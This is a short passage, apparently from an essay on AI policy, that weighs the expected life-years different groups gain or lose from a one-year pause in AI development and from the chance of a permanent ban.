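A pause that might achieve nothing is often still worth trying, since this person loses only about 16 expected years from a year's delay if the risk does not fall. The possibility of a permanent ban is much more serious, especially for a short pause, because one year of safety progress is too small a gain to justify much chance of losing the longer life altogether. Members of the 10-year group lose from a one-year pause even if everything goes as planned, so they would have no selfish reason to support it, however well governments managed it.
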